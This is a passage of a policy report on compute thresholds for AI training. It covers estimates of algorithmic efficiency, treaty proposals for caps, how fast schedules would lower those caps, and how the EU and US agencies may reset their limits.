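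When they extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, the total gain rose to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, slightly below Barnett's range. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the better balance between model size and text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute in larger runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year, slower than the improvement in chips.

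An extreme version of this pattern appears in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), where capability depends on compute C and the quality of algorithms Q as follows:

capability = min(Q, C) × C

Suppose Q rises from 10 to 100. A run with 1,000 units of compute goes from a capability of 10,000 to 100,000. A run with 10 units stays at 100, because it is too small to benefit from the better algorithms. In this model, a regulator who measured a tenfold gain in large runs would be wrong to apply it to small ones.

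Real algorithms probably lie between this extreme and a uniform gain. If so, a steadily falling limit can fall too far. A limit tied to a fixed ability applies to smaller and smaller training runs as algorithms improve, and methods that work best at large scale save less and less compute in those runs. Lowering the limit by an efficiency factor measured on the largest models would then set it below the compute the ability requires, which is a more serious mistake for a cap than for a reporting threshold. The most alarming extrapolations, in which a dangerous model soon needs only a desktop computer, are also less likely if gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues say their results are not compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones.

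The size of this effect is unknown at the scales where governments would set limits. Epoch AI's review notes that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments with at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, then extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Scale also can't explain all of the improvement in models, since they improved in the year before the review although training compute grew little. The older data don't settle the question, because formulas that let the benefits of scale change over time fitted almost as well as the one Ho and colleagues preferred. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that scale makes no difference, because it lacks the data to test this.

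The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, because the advantage of Transformers grows with scale. But the same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary dense Transformer, so the yearly rate of progress relative to that model is zero. A law that refers to "the rate of algorithmic progress" therefore has to specify a reference model and a level of performance, or two honest experts could give the regulator very different numbers.

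A cap could itself change how fast algorithms improve. If large savings appear only in large runs, a ban on such runs would slow progress even without restrictions on research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago's XLab, found that the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were working with ever more compute. Under a cap, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

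### Whether the rate is steady

Anyone who uses a fixed yearly factor also assumes that progress won't speed up or slow down. Ho and colleagues checked for a change by comparing the rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked clearly faster after the start of 2017, but the differences were slight for the other dividing years. The researchers concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though their data were too noisy to rule out a smaller one.

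More recent evidence points to faster progress in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the scores of the most capable models rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. However, its method for detecting acceleration isn't very reliable, as it falsely detected acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of progress inside Anthropic. It spent eleven weeks examining company data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main measurement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8,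 on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

METR measured overall progress in capability, which differs from the efficiency factor. Capability rises with both better methods and more compute, so a company can speed up its progress by buying more chips, without changing its methods. An earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), tracks methods and compute together as effective compute.

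*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance with research. A rise in the efficiency factor is therefore likely, though METR's figure of 2 doesn't mean that the factor has doubled.

A rough calculation shows that a moderate acceleration in capability can correspond to a very large change in the rate at which a compute limit would have to fall. If training compute grows fourfold a year and the efficiency factor is 3, effective compute grows twelvefold. Suppose the capability index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow by 12² = 144 times a year, which would require an efficiency factor of 36 if compute still grew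 fourfold. Under the lower estimate, from models of all developers, the index rises 1.4 times as fast, which would imply a factor of about 8. These figures are illustrations, not METR's results, and some of the rise in the index could come from longer reasoning at the time of use or from tuning to benchmarks.

Outsiders can't fully check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A method that only Anthropic knows doesn't yet reduce the compute a small competitor needs, so the catch-up rate could lag behind. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. A regulator who relied on public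 models would probably notice such a change late.

The speedup has a plausible explanation other than AI accelerating its own development. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the rate of progress has risen but could stay at its new level, and a regulator could correct the factor once. If AI assistance is the main cause, each generation of models could speed up work on the next, and any fixed factor would soon be too low again.

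## Writing a limit that falls on a fixed schedule

The best-known call for a falling compute limit is Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. The article responded to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. It called instead for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. The ceiling would apply to governments and militaries as well as companies. States would track every AI chip sold and, if necessary, destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike.

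Yudkowsky said the limit should fall over time but gave no starting number or rate, and a schedule needs both. Once the law states them, the limit falls every year without anyone making a new decision or testing a model. Later proposals for international agreements give starting numbers but mostly do not specify the rate.

### Starting numbers in the treaty proposals

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty for a global compute cap that would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. They wrote in the draft that dangerous AI will need less compute over time because of better algorithms and discoveries such as new prompting techniques. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. They would still have to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ban if it found compelling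 evidence that people could build human-level AI safely.

*A Narrow Path*, a later plan that Miotti co-wrote, is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the plan's ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and its licensing threshold at 10²⁵. The ban's threshold is a thousand times higher than the earlier treaty's, although algorithms had become more efficient in the meantime.

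In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre also starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and limits the speed at which a model runs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would report their compute if it exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. In an example from Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, an international agency would agree the caps with member states. It could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could offer something like a proof of safety. Aguirre accepts that algorithms may one day make the amount of computation largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate capabilities or risks directly.

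Under Aguirre's accounting rules, the cap would weaken more slowly. The rules add the compute of the base model to that of a fine-tuned model, and the compute of the larger model to that of a model distilled from it. A developer couldn't get under the cap by using little compute to imitate a large model, so a schedule that used these rules could leave distillation out of its efficiency factor. But the regulator would have to know which models a developer had distilled.

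*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 10²⁵ FLOP as a common initial ceiling and suggests that a panel of experts revise it regularly. The panel could adjust the ceiling whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model had. The ceiling would also need a substantial safety margin, because capability tests are still imprecise.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence, monitoring or reporting above (FLOP) |
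|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | No figure |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | 10²² |

The highest and lowest bans differ by a factor of 1,000, which equals more than six years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 per year. For the first few years, where the limit starts can matter more than how fast it falls.

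### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), that proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train without oversight. The draft includes a detailed account of how MIRI chose these numbers. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

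A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. That is about a fortieth of the compute that went into the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them, so anyone can copy and run those models. Governments can't realistically stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think they can prevent large modifications.

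MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning behind the main ban. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws can't be used to estimate this, because they hold only for fixed algorithms and data. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore set the limit slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Both models were close to the frontier, and at the time MIRI did not consider even frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run at the limit would cost around $1 million.

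MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence. This is a narrower aim than stopping every advance beyond existing models, which someone worried mainly about job losses might want. MIRI hopes superintelligence lies well above the current frontier, and it recommends staying below the frontier only because it can't tell how far above it the danger begins. It calls the choice of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that this much compute isn't enough to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts.

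MIRI chose the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP for more practical reasons. Hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, because sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, need about a week to perform that many operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have also appeared harmless so far.

The draft sets no schedule for lowering the thresholds. The head of the coalition's technical body could change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's only members at first, and either could veto the change.

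### A low start in place of a schedule

MIRI also chose a low number to leave room for algorithmic progress during the one to two years it expected to pass before the agreement took effect. It cites the estimate by Ho and colleagues of about threefold progress a year and adds that recent data suggest a much faster trend. If progress is threefold a year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI published the draft, roughly twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. At tenfold a year, the equivalent is 10²⁶ FLOP, and at sixtyfold it is 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than Aguirre's cap would have allowed at the outset. The first of those two years has already passed.

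A low starting limit can thus do some of the work of a schedule. Suppose the ability that lawmakers want to prevent takes m times as much compute as the limit allows. If the limit never changes, the margin lasts

t = ln m / ln g

years, where g is the efficiency factor.

| Initial margin m | Lasts at g = 3 | Lasts at g = 10 | Lasts at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
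| 100 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 20 months |

Lawmakers can write such a limit without knowing g, and developers only have to learn one number. But with a hundredfold margin, the law forbids, from the first day, harmless models that need up to a hundred times as much compute as it allows. A schedule that started at the dangerous level would forbid those models gradually, as they reached the level of ability that lawmakers fear.

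The table also assumes that someone knows m. If a superintelligence would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP with the methods of late 2025, MIRI's ban had a tenfold margin, and progress at a factor of 10 a year has already used it up. If it would have taken 10²⁸ FLOP, the ban could stay unchanged for four years at that rate. MIRI's margin would probably last longer than the formula gives, because its draft also restricts research into better algorithms, but nobody can say how long.

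### The schedule formula and a wrong rate

A schedule replaces part of this margin with a yearly reduction. If the limit starts at L₀ and the law assumes an efficiency factor of g, the limit after t years is

Lₜ = L₀ / gᵗ

With an initial limit (L₀) of 10²⁴ FLOP and an annual reduction factor (g) of 3, the limit falls to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit still produces the same level of ability as before.

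If the true factor is r instead, a run at the limit after t years is worth

L₀ × (r / g)ᵗ

in effective compute, measured with the methods of the starting year. Suppose lawmakers set g at 3 and the true factor is 10. After two years, a lawful run is worth (10/3)², or about 11 times the effective compute that the law first allowed. If the true factor is 60, the run is worth 20², or 400 times as much. The next table shows how the error grows when the law assumes a factor of 3.

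| True factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 11 | 410 |
| 60 | 20 | 400 | 3.2 million |

Overestimating algorithmic progress bans models that would have been lawful at the start. If the law assumes that efficiency grows by a factor of 10 each year and the true factor is 3, a run at the limit after two years is equivalent to only 9% of the original allowance. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have fallen to 10²², MIRI's threshold for monitoring, when lowering it to 1.1 × 10²³ would have been enough to hold ability constant.

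Because the error compounds, lawmakers can estimate how soon they would have to correct the rate. If they can tolerate a tenfold excess, a schedule that sets g at 3 would last 23 months if the true factor is 10, and nine months if it is 60. A schedule that sets g at 10 would last 15 months if the true factor is 60. The wide range of published estimates for g therefore limits how long any schedule can run without correction.

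A schedule with the correct average rate can still fail temporarily, because algorithms don't improve smoothly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress. A schedule with g at 3 would take almost two years to catch up with a similar invention. During that time, developers could lawfully train models well above the intended level.

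A schedule can also allow slow progress. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes a fixed yearly rate of growth for AI. An OOM (order of magnitude) is a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs a year is a factor of about 1.6. If lawmakers applied this target to effective compute and algorithms improved threefold a year, they would divide the limit by about 1.9 each year instead of 3. The errors would compound in the same way.

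### Steps or a continuous decline

A formula that includes t can produce a new limit every day or once a year. If g is 3, a continuous decline lowers the limit by about 0.3% a day, far less than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in compute figures.

Yearly steps are easier to follow, but they let effective compute drift upwards between reductions. Just before a step, a run at the limit has g times as much effective compute as one just after the previous step. Developers would also have a reason to rush their largest runs before each reduction. Lawmakers could keep effective compute from rising above the intended level by setting each year's limit at the continuous curve's year-end value. The first year's limit would then be L₀/g, and the law would be too strict for most of every year. Quarterly steps are a reasonable compromise if g is 3, because each one lowers the limit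 by only 24%, but if g is 10, each would lower it by 44%.

The law must also specify which date determines a training run's limit. Large runs take months, so the limit can fall substantially before a run ends. If the law uses the completion date, a delay from broken hardware could make a lawful run illegal. Using the start date would let a developer begin a very long run early to secure a generous limit, then switch to better methods partway through. MIRI's approval procedure suggests a way to prevent this. Inspectors approve the training code in advance, along with a set of small changes the developer may make during the run. A law that used the approval date could also set a maximum duration for the run.

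Lawmakers also have to fix the unit, because chips can perform more operations per second at lower numerical precision. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Scher and colleagues use either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't reduce their count by switching to a less precise format. If the unit changed during the schedule, the limit could rise or fall without anyone deciding to change it.

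### When the decline should stop

Without a stopping rule, the formula eventually sets limits that are absurdly low. If *A Narrow Path*'s ban threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP fell threefold a year for the 20 years the plan is meant to last, it would end at 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 at full speed can perform in about five minutes. MIRI's ban threshold would reach its own monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about four years if it fell threefold a year, or in two years if it fell tenfold.

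Setting a minimum below which the limit cannot fall would solve this problem. Lawmakers could set it at the point where hobbyists and ordinary computing would otherwise break the law, as MIRI did with its monitoring threshold. A minimum would also keep the limit from falling too far if small runs gain less from new algorithms. But if a dangerous ability became achievable below the minimum, the compute limit would no longer prevent it, and governments would need another kind of rule.

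The schedule could also end when the world has become safer. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Somebody would have to judge when these conditions hold, because the passage of time doesn't guarantee them. Lawmakers who don't want to rely on that judgement could give the schedule an expiry date and require a vote to renew it, though a failed vote would remove the limit altogether.

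### Models trained under an earlier limit

Each time the limit falls, some models that were legal to train will be above it. Miotti and Wasil's treaty bans possession and use as well as development, so a lower threshold would make those models illegal unless the members exempted them. Aguirre's cap applies to all the computation behind a model's output, including training, so nobody could legally run a model once the cap fell below its training compute. MIRI would let people keep using models that predate its agreement.

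Exempting older models is consistent with a scheduled limit. If the assumed factor is right, a model trained at the limit three years ago is about as capable as one trained at today's lower limit. Banning the older model would then not eliminate its abilities, because developers could legally train a new model that is about as capable. The ban would also be hard to enforce once people had copied the weights.

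Further training is a greater risk, because developers can use new methods to improve an old model. The limit on such training therefore has to fall along with the main one. If the threshold for MIRI's main ban fell threefold a year and its 10²³ FLOP limit on further training stayed the same, after about two years a developer could lawfully use more compute to improve an old model than to train a new one. The limit should also apply to the total compute used in successive runs on the same model. MIRI's draft limits each run separately, so a developer could in principle split a large modification into several smaller ones, although inspectors would have to approve any that exceeded 10²² FLOP.

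Aguirre's rules are stricter on this point. They count a base model's compute toward the total for any model fine-tuned from it, so any further training of a model that was at the old limit would exceed the new one. This would rule out any improvement to those models, including small safety corrections, unless the law exempts such corrections.

### Predictability and the cost of error

A published schedule lets companies plan years ahead. A developer can see that a cluster it is about to buy will soon be larger than any lawful run requires, and investors can value the firm accordingly. Governments also avoid having to renegotiate the limit each year with companies that have a large stake in it.

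A schedule also changes what happens when governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to consent to any lasting change. If they couldn't agree, the threshold would stay the same while algorithms improved, and the agreement would gradually permit more capable models. With a schedule in the treaty, the limit would keep falling if they disagreed, and the country that wanted to stop the decline would have to persuade the other. This is probably the strongest reason to write even a rough rate into an international agreement.

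The disadvantage of a fixed schedule is that it slows development by the same amount whether the latest models turn out harmless or alarming. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues instead for flexible measures that governments can update as they learn, so that AI passes slowly through the stages where work to reduce risk is most useful. A reader of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* suggested a partial remedy: limiting training compute but adjusting the limit with a basket of benchmarks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The rate would then respond to new evidence, but this would require regular testing.

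People who expect a catastrophe from superintelligence would rather lower the limit too fast than too slowly. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that setting the size limit for unmonitored clusters too low hampers a few people's interesting projects, while setting it too high means that everyone dies. Applied to a schedule, this argument favours a high value of g.

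The argument is persuasive if the limit may be close to a catastrophic level, but on its own it would justify a reduction of any size. MIRI acknowledges that a threshold set too low would forgo a huge amount of value. Lowering the limit too fast can also make the agreement less safe. The limit would sooner reach sizes that inspectors can't monitor, and more small data centres would be in violation, which is a serious problem if states are prepared to bomb them. Governments that see harmless models banned might also leave, which Miotti and Wasil's treaty would allow with six months' notice.

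For a cap, Epoch AI's best guess of a factor of 10 seems easier to defend than 3. A factor that is too low may let developers train a model that nobody can recall, while one that is too high forbids useful models until someone corrects it. For a reporting threshold, too high a factor mostly adds paperwork.

A low starting limit and a schedule work better together than either does alone, because the initial margin absorbs some of the error in the assumed rate. For example, a limit might start with a hundredfold margin and fall by a factor of 3 each year to match the assumed efficiency gain. If algorithms actually become 10 times as efficient each year, the margin lasts almost four years, compared with two years without the schedule. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, it lasts about 18 months, only five months longer than without the schedule.

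## Giving an agency the power to reset the limit

A legislature that distrusts any fixed rate of adjustment can let an agency revise the limit as evidence comes in. The power to recommend lets the agency advise the legislature, which has to pass a new law before anything changes. The power to amend lets the agency change the limit within bounds that the law sets. The power to designate lets it apply the rules to a single model that used less compute than the limit.

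The table compares the EU's AI Act, three American state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the American ones are all 10²⁶. All five texts impose duties on developers, and none contains a cap.

| Text | Who may act | Power over the number | Can that body lower it? | Used by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
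| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | Amend | Yes | No |
| California, SB 53 | Department of Technology | Recommend | No, needs a new law | No, first report due by January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Recommend | No, needs a new law | No, reports start in 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency | Recommend | No, needs a new law | No, first report due by January 2029 |
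| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Amend, upward only | No | No, still a bill |

### The European Commission

The Commission has the broadest power in the table. The European Commission's *Article 51* page says the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law, so Parliament doesn't have to pass the law again. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change, and it doesn't restrict the size or direction of the change.

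The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the clause as a statutory duty to update the threshold, though the duty applies only "when necessary", and the Commission decides when an update is necessary.

Article 97 gives the Commission this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. The Commission must consult national experts before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to block the act, and either can extend that period by another three.

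So far the Commission has discussed changing the threshold but hasn't done so. In 2025 MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that the Commission would inform member states on 18 September of its plan to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still showed 10²⁵ in September 2026.

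Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. According to MLex, France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their own companies.

The Commission changed a related number much faster. Its guidelines use training compute to judge whether a model counts as general-purpose, and only general-purpose models can be subject to the 10²⁵ threshold. The working paper set the figure at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final guidelines of July 2025 set it at 10²³, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission made this tenfold increase within months. It didn't need a delegated act, because guidelines only explain how it interprets the law. Courts aren't bound by that interpretation, so guidelines give companies less certainty than a delegated act would.

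The guidelines also limit which models a lower threshold could cover. If the Commission reduced the main threshold below 10²³ FLOP, most of the models newly above it would not count as general-purpose. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell to match a constant level of ability would reach 10²³ in about four years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or in two years if it increased tenfold each year.

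The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the threshold is meant to catch. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This lets it cover one unusually efficient model without changing the rules for everyone else, but each designation takes staff time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the evaluation unit just before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. If algorithmic progress produces dozens of such models a year, a unit of that size will struggle to assess them one by one, and changing the threshold becomes more practical.

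### The American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider national and international standards, and should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. Training compute does well on all three criteria, so the department is unlikely to recommend replacing it with test results.

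SB 53 doesn't mention algorithmic efficiency, but the department has to take account of "technological developments", which surely include it. The stated purpose is to ensure the definition keeps applying to models at the frontier, so the department has more reason to recommend raising the limit than lowering it. But the legislature also found that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

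New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the Act, requires a new state office to issue an annual report that includes any updates it recommends. The office can also make rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. But the 10²⁶ figure is in the statutory definition of a frontier model, and the Act gives the office no express power to change it. If the office tried to change the figure by rule, a developer would have a strong case against it.

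The rewrite also removed a clause that would have compensated for some algorithmic progress. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, so reaching them would not have required changing the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a reporting clause much like New York's.

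California nearly gave a state agency a stronger power. Under SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, the agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. It could have lowered the threshold, but with little effect, because the bill's $100 million cost test would still have excluded cheaper new models. A lawmaker who wants an agency to be able to lower a compute threshold therefore has to check that a separate cost test doesn't cancel the change.

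### The federal government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP applied until the Secretary issued a definition. The Secretary could have raised or lowered the threshold, but had not replaced it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

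Some bills would have left the decision with Congress. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) directs the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes at least every two years. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill, which would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but require Congress to approve it by joint resolution.

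The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further, but only upward changes are allowed. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold, and would have to review it at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. A change would require public notice and comment and would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published.

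Under the bill's criteria, the Under Secretary must choose the threshold that best covers the models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Once better algorithms make a dangerous ability achievable with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, meeting these criteria would require a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary can only keep the threshold where it is or raise it. If the Under Secretary raised it by mistake, they could perhaps repeal that rule and return to 10²⁶ FLOP, but could never go below that.

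Letting an agency raise the limit but not lower it makes sense if the main worry is covering too many companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But the bill already protects small companies by applying its heavier duties only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The sponsors could therefore let the Under Secretary lower the compute figure without imposing audits on start-ups.

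The bill doesn't let officials designate models below the threshold either. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as a power over frontier models, which the bill defines as those above 10²⁶ FLOP. An equally dangerous model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be exempt. The bill would also prevent states from imposing new obligations like those in the California, New York and Illinois laws, so a state couldn't cover such a model by setting a lower threshold of its own.

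LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committees on 23 July and lists no further action as of September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

An executive order of June 2026 sets no compute figure. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) must develop classified tests of models' abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models" under a voluntary framework. More efficient algorithms can't weaken this definition, because it depends on what a model can do. But Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function, which would leave developers unsure which models will be covered.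 Officials also can't use designation to enforce a cap, because they can test a model only after it has been trained.

### What a delay costs

While an agency gathers evidence, consults and waits for its rule to take effect, algorithms keep improving. If the whole process takes m months, the limit is too high on its first day by a factor of

g^(m/12)

If a reset takes 18 months, the limit erodes by a factor of about 5 (3^1.5) when algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, and by a factor of about 32 (10^1.5) when they become 10 times more efficient each year.

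| Delay | Erosion at g = 3 | Erosion at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3 | 10 |
| 18 months | 5.2 | 32 |
| 42 months | 47 | 3,200 |

An eighteen-month delay is realistic even for a state that acts promptly. The governor signed SB 53 almost nine months after its introduction in January 2025, and most California laws take effect the January after they are signed. If the Department of Technology gathers evidence in mid-2026 and reports at the end of the year, the legislature can pass a bill in 2027 that applies from January 2028. If the legislature ignores the report for one session, the delay grows to 30 months.

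The bottom row applies to an agency that takes 18 months to complete each reset and starts one every two years. By the time a new threshold takes effect, the evidence behind the old one is 42 months old. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would by then miss models that reach the original level with only 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

An agency can compensate by setting the limit for a later date. If it expects its rule to take effect in 18 months and last for two years, it can choose the right number for the middle of that period, 30 months away, by dividing today's figure by g^2.5. If g is 3, this means dividing by about 16. The limit would then be three times too low when it took effect and three times too high when the next one replaced it. But the agency would have to forecast g, as anyone writing a fixed schedule must, and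 would lose part of the advantage of deciding case by case.

Delay also hurts companies that want a higher threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so in the year after the Commission was due to brief member states, the European threshold fell by about three quarters relative to those runs. More developers had to notify the Commission about models that were no longer close to the frontier.

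MIRI's draft treaty would allow a faster procedure, in which the head of its technical body could lower the limit immediately and seek approval afterwards. This power seems hard to justify for a reporting threshold, since algorithms would become only 1.7 times as efficient during six months' notice at the lower rate. But with a cap, six months could be enough time for a developer to train a model that the agency has already decided is too dangerous.

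### Export limits on computers

American export controls on high-performance computers are an example of a computing limit that a government reset repeatedly over many years. The limit applied to a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

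The Clinton administration announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999 and three more over the next 18 months, to 12,500, 28,000 and then 85,000. The Bush administration raised the limit to 190,000 in January 2002. By then it had risen 95-fold in six years, slightly more than doubling each year on average.

Officials raised the limit because ordinary computers had become so fast. Foreign buyers could easily get machines and chips that had once been rare, so controlling them imposed costs on American manufacturers and did little for security.

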